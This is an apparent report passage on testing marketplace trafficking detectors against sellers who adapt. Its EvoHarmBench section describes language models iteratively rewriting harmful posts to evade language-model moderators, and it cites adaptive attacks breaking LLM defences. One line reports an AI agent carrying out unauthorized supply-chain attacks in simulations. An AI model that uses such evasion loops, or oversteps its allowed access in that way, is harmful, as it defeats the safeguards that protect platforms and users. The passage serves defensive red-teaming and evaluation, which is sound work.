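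If developers keep choosing the version of a detector that scores best on one test set, they gradually fit the detector to that set. A published set can also end up in the training data of later language models. A private test set gives a better final estimate of performance if developers seldom use it.

Even a private set with careful splits contains only what sellers had already written, so it can't measure what they will do after a rejection. Suppose a detector has 90% recall on such a set, and a seller whose listing it catches posts five new versions. If each version had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is

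1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If the detector recognises something the seller can't change, such as the goods themselves, it may catch all five versions. If the seller learns from each rejection, the chance of success could be much higher than 41%. The detector could have the same score on a fixed test set in all three cases.

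## Tests in which the adversary adapts

If a detector stops 80% of attempts and the tries are independent, a seller who tries ten times gets at least one listing through 89% of the time:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

In an adaptive test, the adversary sees some result of each attempt and tries again. This can show whether attempts are independent. The table gives possible results for three detectors that each stop 80% of first attempts.

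| What happens after a rejection | 1 try | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next version has the same 20% chance | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| The seller learns, and the chance rises by 5 percentage points each time | 20% | 58% | 84% | Over 99% |
| The detector relies on something the seller can't change, so every later version fails too | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If tries are independent, a detector would have to stop about 99% of single attempts to hold a seller's chance of getting past it at least once in ten tries to 10%. Limiting the number of tries may be easier. Banning sellers after three rejections would lower the chance from 89% to 49%, provided they can't open another account.

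### What the test must specify

A threat model states what the adversary knows, what it wants, what it can do and what resources it has. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment can disprove the claim that the defence works. Success rates also depend on the threat model, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing rates from different threat models.

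For a trafficking detector, the threat model needs at least five entries. The example is hypothetical and describes a moderately determined wildlife seller.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What the seller knows about the detector | The platform's published rules |
| Feedback | What the seller sees after each attempt, and when | Whether the post is still up a day later |
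| Tries | How many versions and accounts the seller can use | Ten versions, four accounts |
| Cost | Time, money and lost accounts | Ten minutes per version, two hours per new account |
| Buyer's understanding | Who must understand the offer, and how many of them | At least two of ten strangers can name the animal |

A test that shows the seller the detector's score can find weaknesses in far fewer tries, although sellers on a real platform rarely see a score. If the score drops from 0.95 to 0.80, the seller knows that the second version came closer to evading detection, whereas two versions marked only "removed" look equally bad.

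Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the adversary knows how the defence works, since a defence that holds against a fully informed adversary will also hold against a less informed one. They allow the defender to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and the adversary can't extract it by querying the system. A random choice of which accounts to review meets both conditions, but a lexicon is hard to replace and sellers can extract its terms through queries.

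A platform could therefore run the test twice, once with a realistic seller and once with a fully informed one. The first result estimates current risk, and the second shows how much of the detector's performance depends on sellers' ignorance.

The last entry in the table requires a disguised listing to still make an offer, so the adversary can't win by posting nonsense. Malware researchers similarly count a disguised malicious program as a success only if it still does its damage. The comprehension curves described earlier suggest that heavy disguise often makes the offer incomprehensible.

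### EvoHarmBench

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an adaptive test published in August 2026 by researchers led by a team at Alibaba, includes this requirement. It starts with 5,002 real texts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms, each of which had passed a platform's moderation before a user reported it. The texts fall into five categories: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that draws users away to another site or account. Software grouped them into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 texts with similar meanings and disguises.

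The researchers used 13 language models as moderators and tested each one on every cluster in a loop:

1. A language model rewrites all the texts in the cluster, following one shared strategy.
2. The moderator passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. A comparison model scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the original harmful meaning survives.
4. Another model uses these results to propose a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it raises the cluster's score.

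The loop runs for 12 rounds. For a strategy *s* and a cluster *X*, the score is

Score(*s*; *X*) = (1/|*X*|) × Σ *b*ₓ*c*ₓ, over every text *x* in *X*,

where |*X*| is the number of texts, *b*ₓ is 1 if the moderator passes the rewrite and 0 if it blocks it, and *c*ₓ is the comparison model's score. The headline result uses a simpler count, the share of texts for which *b*ₓ = 1 and *c*ₓ is at least 0.5.

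Suppose a cluster has four texts. The moderator passes three rewrites, with meaning scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and blocks the fourth. The score is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.425. A plain evasion rate would be 75%, but the headline count is 50% because it excludes the third rewrite, which has lost most of its meaning.

The table gives the results for the seven leading models. The first column of figures shows how the moderators judged the 5,002 texts when none had been rewritten.

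| Moderator | Missed, no rewriting | Missed after 12 rounds, meaning intact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The 80.3% is the share of texts that get through when the rewriting model applies the strategy it has already learned, not the chance that at least one of 12 tries succeeds. Further tries would presumably raise it. But the loop tuned each strategy on the same texts used to compute the score, so the strategy might do worse on new ones.

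Most of the increase came in the early rounds. It was also large for some kinds of text that the moderators had handled perfectly. In one cluster, which promoted accounts on other social media, they caught every original but missed 94% of the rewrites on average. A fixed test set of only the originals would not have revealed this weakness. Wildlife and drug sellers similarly invite buyers to private chats, although the study didn't test their invitations.

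Training on ordinary moderation data made little difference. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 5,000 posts from a working moderation system, half of them harmful. The share of successful rewrites fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model but rose slightly for the other two, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%. Because these posts did not come from the adaptive loop, the result is weak evidence about adversarial training, which uses examples made to defeat the detector.

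### How far to trust the 80%

The result depends heavily on which model plays the adversary. In the main test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did the rewriting, comparing and strategy revision. Jian and colleagues then replaced it in all three roles while keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator. The success rate dropped from 73.0% to 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and to 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which refused, toned down the text or returned a warning for 79% of requests.

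Gemini had missed 37.1% of the texts before any rewriting, so the GPT-5.5 adversary did worse than no adversary. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats such results as a warning sign, because an adaptive attack should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores the defence. If it doesn't, the test is probably at fault. A platform that simulated sellers with a model that refuses the task could easily mistake the refusals for the strength of its detector.

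The adversary in the main test also had advantages that few sellers have. It received the moderator's reason for every decision, and with an average of 22 texts per cluster, 12 rounds gave it more than 260 decisions to learn from. Nobody banned its accounts. The moderators' instructions, at least for the advertising category, told them to pass a text when there wasn't enough evidence. That may have raised the miss rate, but it can't explain why the rate rose with rewriting, because the instructions were the same without it.

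A comparison model also judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. To check its judgments, human annotators examined 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. They agreed with the model on 228 of the 272 it had counted as successes (84%), but found that 128 of the 166 it had rejected (77%) still conveyed the harmful meaning. Jian and colleagues therefore call their measure a conservative lower bound.

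The figures don't guarantee that. If the same error rates held for the seven leading models, about 67% of all texts would be both counted as successes and confirmed by people. The 19.7% of texts not counted as successes, which either failed moderation or passed with a low meaning score, could add at most 15 points. The human-judged figure would be between 67% and 82%, still far above 38%.

EvoHarmBench has more limits as a test of trafficking detection. Its texts are all in Chinese, it includes no pictures, and none of its five categories covers wildlife, drugs or weapons. It also contains no lawful posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score. EvoHarmBench shows that rewriting in response to feedback can defeat capable moderators, but it gives no evasion rate that a wildlife marketplace could use as an estimate.

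It is well established in machine-learning security that defences can do well in their original tests and still fail against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that broke 12 defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success.

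### A red team for a trafficking detector

A red team is a group of people or AI systems that play the adversary, with permission, to find a detector's failures. The closest published precedent for trafficking is a small simulation in *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024). AI agents played the buyer and seller in an illegal pet trade while a third agent tried to stop any conversation about it. The researchers then interviewed both agents to check whether the seller had understood which animal the buyer wanted, and whether the buyer had understood the seller's time, place and contact person.

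Agents running on GPT-4 could reliably avoid the supervisor after about ten rounds, compared with about 25 for GPT-3.5. But the supervisor had to block all pet trading, so the study couldn't measure errors on lawful sales. The buyer also knew that a deal was under way, whereas a stranger scrolling past a listing would not. The later study *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) separates strategies for avoiding detection from strategies for conveying information, since the two goals conflict.

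A test for a working detector needs stronger adversaries, independent readers and lawful listings. It could run as follows:

1. The platform writes the threat model and makes a sealed copy of the detector, with its threshold fixed.
2. Organisers prepare a set of illegal offers as bare facts, such as the species, price and method of delivery.
3. Domain experts and AI agents play sellers. They turn each offer into a listing and submit it to the copy.
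4. The copy returns only the feedback that the threat model allows, and the sellers revise any listing it rejects until they run out of tries.
5. People who have seen neither the offers nor the earlier versions read the listings that got through and write down what is for sale.
6. The same copy, with the same threshold, checks a large set of lawful listings.

Human experts and AI agents can both play the sellers. The experts might include former wildlife investigators and researchers who study drug markets. They know what buyers expect to see in a listing, while AI agents can produce far more versions of one. Including people is worth the expense, because in a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, human attackers as a group succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

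Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a similar test for AI assistants. They want testers to be more competent, on average, than the people they represent, and to have adequate resources and incentives. Real sellers will still far outnumber the red team. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests compensating by giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or a looser threshold. It also recommends separating the red team from the developers to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

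Suppose ten people read each listing that gets past the detector, and a listing counts as understood if at least two of them can name the goods. A listing that half of all buyers would understand passes this check 99% of the time, and one that 5% would understand passes about 9% of the time. A seller with one animal may need only one buyer, so the results should include the share of readers who understood each listing, as well as whether it passed. Organisers should also mix in vague but lawful listings, or readers may learn to answer "something illegal" whenever the wording is odd.

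Testing on a sealed copy of a site keeps the test listings away from real buyers. Facebook (2020) described a similar simulation of its whole platform, called WW, in which bots could try to buy guns or drugs using the site's actual code without contacting real users. WW was then at a research-only stage. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) explain in *WES* that the bots must also stay out of the company's production metrics and must not overload or crash the live system. If simulated listings entered the metrics, a red-team exercise could look like a surge in illegal trade.

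AI agents need their own containment measures. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which target software that other systems depend on, in simulations. An agent that plays a seller should therefore have no internet access, real accounts or means of payment, and a person should be able to stop it at any time.

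A copy of a platform has no real customers, competitors or user reports, so measuring their effects requires other methods, such as listings that researchers plant on a live platform with its permission.

The test needs lawful listings, because otherwise the developer could pass by lowering the threshold until the detector flagged anything ambiguous. The set should include the lawful listings most likely to be wrongly flagged, such as captive-bred parrots, bone carvings and empty gun cases, and a random sample of ordinary traffic for estimating the false positive rate. Ahlgren and colleagues set a similar standard for changes to Facebook, which had to frustrate rule-breakers with little or no noticeable effect on normal users.

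Lawful sellers also try again after a rejection. Some testers could play breeders with valid papers and count the attempts they need to get a listing accepted. If traffickers need three tries on average and breeders need four, the detector hinders lawful sellers more than traffickers.

### Plotting results by number of tries

The main result should be a curve. For each number of tries *k*,

*E*(*k*) = share of offers with at least one version, among the first *k*, that passed the detector and that readers understood.

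The table shows why a single point on the curve isn't enough. Both detectors are hypothetical, and both flag 0.5% of lawful listings.

| Tries allowed | Detector A, *E*(*k*) | Detector B, *E*(*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 35% | 26% |
| 10 | 70% | 32% |

A looks twice as good as B on first attempts, but B is better against sellers who can try three or more times. A platform that bans accounts quickly and can keep banned sellers out might still choose A.

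Averages across testers can hide failures. Suppose three testers each get four of ten offers past the detector. The first succeeds with offers 1 to 4, the second with 4 to 7 and the third with 7 to 10. The average success rate is 40%, but every offer got through for at least one tester. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of attacks on image classifiers, recommends scoring each item by the most successful attack on it, which gives 100% here. This measure matters most where sellers share methods, as the members of the Jakarta animal groups did with their price codes.

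Attempts to evade the detector also differ in how much time they take, because some lead to a ban. If the detector banned testers' accounts during the exercise, they would spend much of it opening new ones. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have lost one, and adding a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

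The seller in the threat model needs ten minutes per version and two hours per new account. If a ban followed every third rejection, a seller who succeeded on the tenth try would have had nine rejections and three bans. The ten versions would take 100 minutes and the three new accounts 360, so replacing banned accounts would take up nearly four-fifths of the 460 minutes. A second curve with hours on the horizontal axis would show this and help the platform judge whether sellers would bother.

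The number of offers limits how precise these curves can be. With 100 offers and an *E*(10) of 30%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and it is wider if one tester's successes all use the same trick. A five-point difference between two detectors could easily be due to chance.

### Legal limits

A red team pretends to commit crimes, so it needs legal advice before it starts. In Britain, for example, offering to supply a controlled drug is an offence even if the person has no drugs. Running the exercise in a sealed copy of the platform, where the public can't see or accept an offer, should remove much of the risk. The platform's written permission should name the testers, the systems they may use, the permitted methods and the end date.

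Outside researchers have fewer options. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes studies in which researchers created false identities to test social media platforms, and often hid the deception because disclosing it would have changed the results. Creating such accounts can break a platform's terms and may raise questions under anti-fraud law. Researchers who want to test a trafficking detector should ask the platform for access instead of creating false accounts.

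The companies that supply AI models also restrict how they can be used. Cai and colleagues had planned to simulate drug trafficking, but switched to trade in pets because of the usage policies for GPT models. A platform may therefore need the supplier's agreement before it uses a model as a simulated seller. The platform should also report how often the model refused, so that nobody counts a refusal as a detection.

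Real listings used as starting material contain personal data. Jian and colleagues used software to mask names, phone numbers, addresses and account details, removed timestamps and user handles, and had people check a random tenth of the texts for any remaining personal data.

### Handling the findings safely

A successful red team produces listings known to get past a working detector. Only people who need the team's records to fix the problem should have access to them, and AI agents' logs should be protected as carefully as the listings. Reports for a wider audience can describe each weakness by category, such as "the detector misses goods that appear only in the picture", and include the threat model and the curves without quoting the listings.

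Fixing the tested detector may not be enough. Jian and colleagues took rewrites developed against one leading model and submitted them unchanged to others. Between 49% and 55% got through with their meaning intact. If the same is true of listings, a weakness found on one marketplace probably exists on others, and their operators should be told before anything is published. Jian and colleagues say they will release their framework only to researchers who agree to use it defensively, and will withhold the raw texts.

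People outside the red team also find failures, and they need somewhere to report them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% offered no channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Those companies are not marketplaces, but a marketplace could have the same gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, could help with bypassed AI safeguards. A bounty for trafficking detectors would need a sealed copy of the detector for outsiders to test, or it would pay people to post illegal offers on the live site.

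### When to test again

The results of an adaptive test apply only to the version of the detector that was tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, so if the developer changes the detector, the adversary has to start again with knowledge of the new version. Rerunning the old listings shows only whether the developer fixed the old failures. A new threshold, kind of goods or language is also a reason to retest, as is an investigator's report of an unfamiliar disguise.

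An unchanged detector can become easier to beat as sellers' tools improve. Cai and colleagues' agents needed less than half as many rounds against the same supervisor with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends regular reassessment for this kind of reason, and also recommends having outside parties gather or check the evidence.

The interval between tests should depend on how quickly the platform can respond. Suppose it runs the full test every 13 weeks and needs six weeks to correct a weakness. A disguise that begins to work just after one test could then succeed for 19 weeks. Tests with automated sellers could run every week at little cost, which would shorten the worst case to seven weeks for the weaknesses they find. The experts and human readers would look for the rest each quarter.

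## Measuring the effect on live markets

A test on a sealed copy of a platform can't show whether a detector reduces illegal trade among real buyers and sellers. Companies often point to removals instead. The members of the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online took down 63.3 million prohibited listings between 2018 and 2025, Mongabay reports, but the Coalition didn't say which platforms had carried them. Removals depend on two unknowns:

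removals = recall × number of illegal listings.

If a platform removes 1,000 illegal listings one year and 2,000 the next, its detector may have become twice as good at finding them, or sellers may have posted twice as many. To tell these apart, someone has to estimate recall or the number of illegal listings without relying on the detector.

### Random-sample audits

In a random-sample audit, reviewers label listings from the whole platform, including those the detector didn't flag. The main difficulty is that illegal listings are rare. If one listing in 1,000 is illegal, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 10, and chance could easily make the count 5 or 15. Comparing two such audits therefore couldn't reliably show that the trade had fallen by a third.

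A platform can improve the estimate by reviewing a larger share of suspicious listings than of other listings and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a risk score puts 20,000 of the platform's 1,000,000 listings in a high-risk group.

| Group | Listings | Reviewed | Found illegal | Estimated illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20,000 | 2,000 | 80 | 800 |
| All others | 980,000 | 8,000 | 2 | 245 |

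The estimated total is 1,045 illegal listings, including 245 outside the high-risk group. Each illegal listing found in the high-risk group represents 10 listings, while each one found outside it represents about 122, so the estimate of 245 is very uncertain. Leaving it out, however, would omit the illegal listings that the risk score misses.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more refined version that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and the estimate gives less weight to items more likely to be selected. A language model labels the sample, and Pinterest checks the model's labels against human experts' labels. The system covers several content policies, but nobody has shown that it works for trafficking.

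Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that went to prohibited content,

prevalence = Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ,

where *C*ⱼ is the number of views of item *j*, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. This suits content that harms the people who see it. A parrot listing with five views can still lead to a sale, so an audit of trafficking should count listings as well as views.

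Labelling errors can also distort the result. If θ is the true prevalence, *r* the labeller's recall and *f* the share of lawful items it wrongly labels as violations, then

measured prevalence = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

With θ at 0.1%, *r* at 90% and *f* at 0.1%, the measured prevalence is about 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them:

θ = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

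The correction works only if the auditor measures *r* on realistic examples. Reviewers who don't know a code word will label listings that use it as lawful. If the examples used to measure *r* came from the same reviewers, the correction won't account for those listings either.

Counting user reports takes less work than an audit, but Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports. Reports may be even less informative about trafficking, since a buyer who wants the animal has little reason to report the seller.

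### Seeded test listings

A platform can also plant listings that it knows to be prohibited and count how many the detector finds. If it seeds 200 and the detector flags 120, recall on those listings is 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the detector also found 1,200 real illegal listings in the same period, the estimated total would be

1,200 / 0.60 = 2,000.

Measuring recall with seeded listings assumes that they are as hard to find as real ones. Their designers can include only disguises they know about, which makes recall look too high. Using new accounts with no followers may also inflate recall, because their listings may look more suspicious than those of an established seller. Designers can reduce both problems by copying the mix of goods, languages and disguises in recent investigations and by using accounts with a realistic history.

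Seeding also needs safeguards. The platform can run the planted listings through its live detector while hiding them from searches and feeds, so that no buyer replies. It should leave them out of its removal statistics and tell the police unit that handles its referrals about them. The moderators who review flags should know that such tests happen but not which listings are planted.

### Estimating what two searches missed

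Outsiders usually can't draw a random sample or plant listings, but they can compare independent searches. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many in a later catch have marks.

Suppose Search A finds 200 illegal listings and Search B finds 150, with 30 in common. Search A found 30 of Search B's 150 listings, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all illegal listings, the total is 200 / 0.20 = 1,000. In general,

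*N* = *n*ₐ × *n*ᵦ / *m* = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000,

where *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers found and *m* is the overlap. Together the searches found 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different listings, so they missed about 680. Because the overlap is only 30, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 700 to 1,260 for the total.

Online markets can violate all four assumptions that *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists for the formula: the population stays the same between searches, no marks are lost or misread, the searches are independent, and every member is equally likely to be found.

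Using the same lexicon in both searches is an especially serious mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 illegal listings, but only 400 contain a term in the lexicon. Search A finds 200 of those 400 and Search B finds 150. Even if the searches are otherwise independent, they will have about 200 × 150 / 400 = 75 listings in common, and the estimate will be

200 × 150 / 75 = 400.

The estimate of 400 listings leaves out the 600 that avoid the lexicon. More searches with the same terms would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the total of 1,000.

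This is an extreme case of positive dependence, in which a listing found by one search is more likely to turn up in the other. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that positive dependence makes an estimate too low and negative dependence makes it too high. Prompt removals can cause negative dependence. If the platform removes half of Search A's 200 listings before Search B begins, and Search B finds 15% of the remaining 900, it will find 135 listings and share only 15 with Search A. The estimate rises to 200 × 135 / 15 = 1,800. Researchers can avoid this by running both searches at the same time and reporting nothing until both are complete.

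It also helps to use different methods, such as a text search, an image search and a search that follows links from known sellers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three data sources, because two aren't enough to tell whether they depend on each other. Even with three, researchers can't count listings that none of the sources could have found.

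In *A novel application of mark-recapture to examine behaviour*, Yeo, McCrea and Roberts (2017) used capture-recapture to study ivory sellers on eBay's British site. They searched the site once a week for eight weeks in 2014, and two former law enforcement experts identified 42 to 67 elephant ivory items each week. In the best model, about 9% of sellers had a 54% chance of being found in any given week, and the rest had a 2% chance. If a seller stayed for all eight weeks, the searches would almost certainly find them if they were in the smaller group, but would have only a 15% chance if they were in the larger one.

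The model estimated 710 sellers with a standard error of 1,125, so Yeo and colleagues drew no conclusion about the total. Their search terms also included the word "ivory", so they missed sellers who avoid it. The method showed more clearly that a small group of persistent sellers, often with several items each, was much easier to find than occasional sellers. An investigator could use the method to track that group even without a reliable total.

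### What Avaaz's test of Facebook measured

Avaaz's *Towards extinction* (2022) details the Facebook test mentioned earlier. Four researchers with no background in wildlife investigations searched in English, Spanish and Portuguese on 21 and 22 December 2021. They documented 129 posts in which users appeared to be buying or selling species listed in CITES Appendix I or II, and outside experts checked the posts. On 24 February 2022 the researchers reported every post that was still live.

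| Stage | Share gone | Approximate number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the researchers reported anything | 13% of 129 | 17 |
| Up to a week after they reported the rest | 43% of 112 | 48 |
| Still live at the last check | 50% of 129 | 64 |

The counts are calculated from rounded percentages. Some posts also had less than a week before the researchers' last check, which was on either 28 February or 3 March.

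The 13% may overstate or understate Facebook's recall, because the sample was biased in both directions and nobody knows which bias was larger. The sample couldn't include posts that Facebook had removed before 21 December, which makes the company look worse. But novices using plain search terms would have missed most disguised posts, and leaving those out flatters the company. Avaaz also counted posts that warranted further investigation, including some that may have offered captive-bred animals, so the test doesn't show how many sales were illegal. It can't show who took a post down either, because sellers may delete their own posts after a sale.

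The test is better evidence about the effect of user reports. Almost three times as many posts disappeared in the week after the reports as in the nine weeks before them. Reporting probably caused most of that increase, although Avaaz left no comparison group of unreported posts. Dozens of posts stayed up after being reported, even though the platform no longer had to find them.

Reuters reported that Meta called it unfair to judge its enforcement on just 129 posts. The technology site Input reported that Meta also blamed traffickers' changing tactics, and Meta later gave the same explanation when Bellingcat asked about price codes. WWF reports that Meta removed 7.6 million pieces of content in 2023 under its policies on endangered species and live animals. Meta also cites its ban on selling endangered species, its search warnings and its work with conservation groups.

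Meta is right that 129 posts found by keyword can't represent all of Facebook, but its 7.6 million removals don't show how much remained. A random-sample audit could estimate that. Gray and Haysom found no clear published evidence from Meta of how well its automated tools work on wildlife. In *Wildlife Conservationists Call on Meta* (2026), Freeland, ENV-Vietnam and International Wildlife Trust say that Facebook used to remove posts they reported but has responded less in the past two years, which they attribute to staff cuts, though they give no removal rates. Repeating Avaaz's test with the same search terms, and leaving a random half of the posts unreported for a week, would be a fairly cheap way to check.

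### Measuring displacement after a takedown

Even a correct count for one platform can't show whether trade stopped or moved elsewhere. A study of another illegal service, websites called booters that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for a few dollars, offers a good model for measuring the difference. A DDoS attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues examined two rounds of police seizures of booters, in December 2022 and May 2023.

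Police took down 48 booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, in the first round of seizures. Of these, 25 returned under new web addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in the second round returned, in a median of 42 hours. The new addresses attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, so anyone measuring only those sites might have concluded that police had eliminated most of the business.

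Vu and colleagues also measured attacks, whichever booter had sold them. They used four sources covering two years: two networks of honeypots, which are decoy devices that record attempts to misuse them, alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and the totals that booters publish about themselves. For each source they fitted an interrupted time series,

log(expected attacks in week *t*) = trend + season + *b* × *D*ₜ,

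where *D*ₜ is 1 during the weeks of the possible effect and 0 otherwise. The model compares each week with the number of attacks that the trend and time of year would predict. A *b* of −0.50 means that attacks were exp(−0.50) = 0.61 times the expected number, or 39% lower. The last two columns are calculated in this way from the published coefficients.

| Source | Weekly attacks, before and after the first round | Reduction against the expected number | 95% interval |
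|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 3% to 62% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 13% to 63% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 4% to 26% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 5% to 20% |

UDP attacks exploit an internet protocol that booters commonly use. NETSCOUT's count of attacks using another protocol, TCP, showed no significant effect, which supports the view that the seizures caused the drop. But attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sources had also recorded a significant drop in December 2021, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured effect as an upper bound.

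Attacks recovered within about six weeks, and the second round had no clear effect in any source. Two large booters had escaped both rounds, but most of the recovery came from new, smaller ones. Visits to the seized booters stayed low while attacks returned to normal, which suggests that customers had found other suppliers or methods.

A study of trafficking could copy this design by choosing a group of platforms in advance and searching them all the same way every week for many months, before and after one platform introduces a new detector. The earlier searches are needed to avoid the gap in the WeChat figures from China.

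But trafficking has no equivalent to the attack counts. A DDoS attack leaves a trace on somebody's network no matter who sold it, while the sale of a pangolin in a private chat may leave none. A fall in listings across every monitored platform would be stronger evidence than a fall on one, though sellers could still have moved to unmonitored private groups.

### Introducing a detector region by region

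A platform can make its before-and-after comparison more convincing by switching on a new detector in different regions at different times. Regions that don't yet have the detector show what would have happened without it. If listings fall in each region soon after the detector arrives there, coincidence is a less likely explanation, especially if the platform chose the order at random.

The closest real example also concerns DDoS attacks. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people in the UK that the attacks are illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on UK targets stayed level for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The apparent effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

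Comparing regions can badly misstate a detector's effect when sellers move between them. Suppose two regions start with 1,000 illegal listings each, and both would have fallen to 900 without the detector. A detector in Region A prevents 200 listings and pushes another 100 into Region B. Region A then has 600 listings and Region B has 1,000, so the comparison suggests that the detector prevented 400 listings, twice the actual number.

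| | Before | After, without the detector | After, with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| Region B | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,600 |

Listings fell by 400 in Region A and stayed the same in Region B, so a simple comparison of the two suggests that the detector prevented 400 listings. The real reduction is 200. Each listing that moved from Region A to Region B adds two to the estimate, because it lowers Region A's count by one and raises Region B's by one. Comparing regions with different languages or little shared shipping would reduce this error.

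The listing counts should come from audits or independent searches that use the same method in every region. If they come from the new detector's own flags, the number of listings may appear to rise wherever the platform switches it on.

### Choosing what to measure

The number of listings is only a proxy for the number of animals, drugs or weapons sold. Other measures track sales or sellers' behaviour more closely, but each can be misleading.

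| Measure | Sign of success | Other explanations | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a listing survives | Shorter | Sellers delete listings after a sale | Platforms; outsiders who revisit public pages |
| Time to sale | Longer | Demand has fallen for other reasons | Buyers and sellers; platforms with their own checkout |
| Price | Higher, if sellers find it harder to supply buyers | Supply has fallen for other reasons; fewer buyers can push prices down | Anyone, for public asking prices; police, for some sale prices |
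| Repeat sellers | Fewer banned sellers return | They return without being recognised | Platforms |
| Seizures | No clear direction | Police and customs search more or less often | Police and customs |

Survival time is most informative when compared with time to sale. If 60 of 100 animals sell within a day and the platform removes listings after two days, it can prevent at most 40 of the sales, even with perfect recall. Cutting the delay to a few hours might prevent more sales than raising recall from 80% to 90%. But outsiders seldom know when an animal sold, because buyers and sellers usually finish the deal in private.

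Prices are easier to collect but harder to interpret. About 60% of the advertisements in the Global Monitoring System gave a price, and Gray and Haysom stress that the $66 million total is based on asking prices, not confirmed sales. *Economic value of illegal wildlife trade entering the USA* notes that online prices can mix legal and illegal goods and that data on actual illegal transactions are very scarce. A change in the asking price for one species on one platform is more informative than a total value because the mix of goods affects it less.

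Seizures are the weakest measure of a detector's effect on the market. *From Forest Extraction to Digital Markets* treats them as evidence of contact with enforcement, not as an unbiased measure of how common trafficking is. A detector that sends police better leads could increase seizures while trade falls. A platform would probably learn most by combining an audited count of illegal listings, how long each stays up, and the share of banned sellers who return. Outside investigators can add searches on other platforms.

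### What the law requires platforms and police to disclose

Platforms hold most of the data these methods need, so the law largely determines what outsiders can measure. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users there) to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. They must also pay for an independent audit every year. All but the smallest platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

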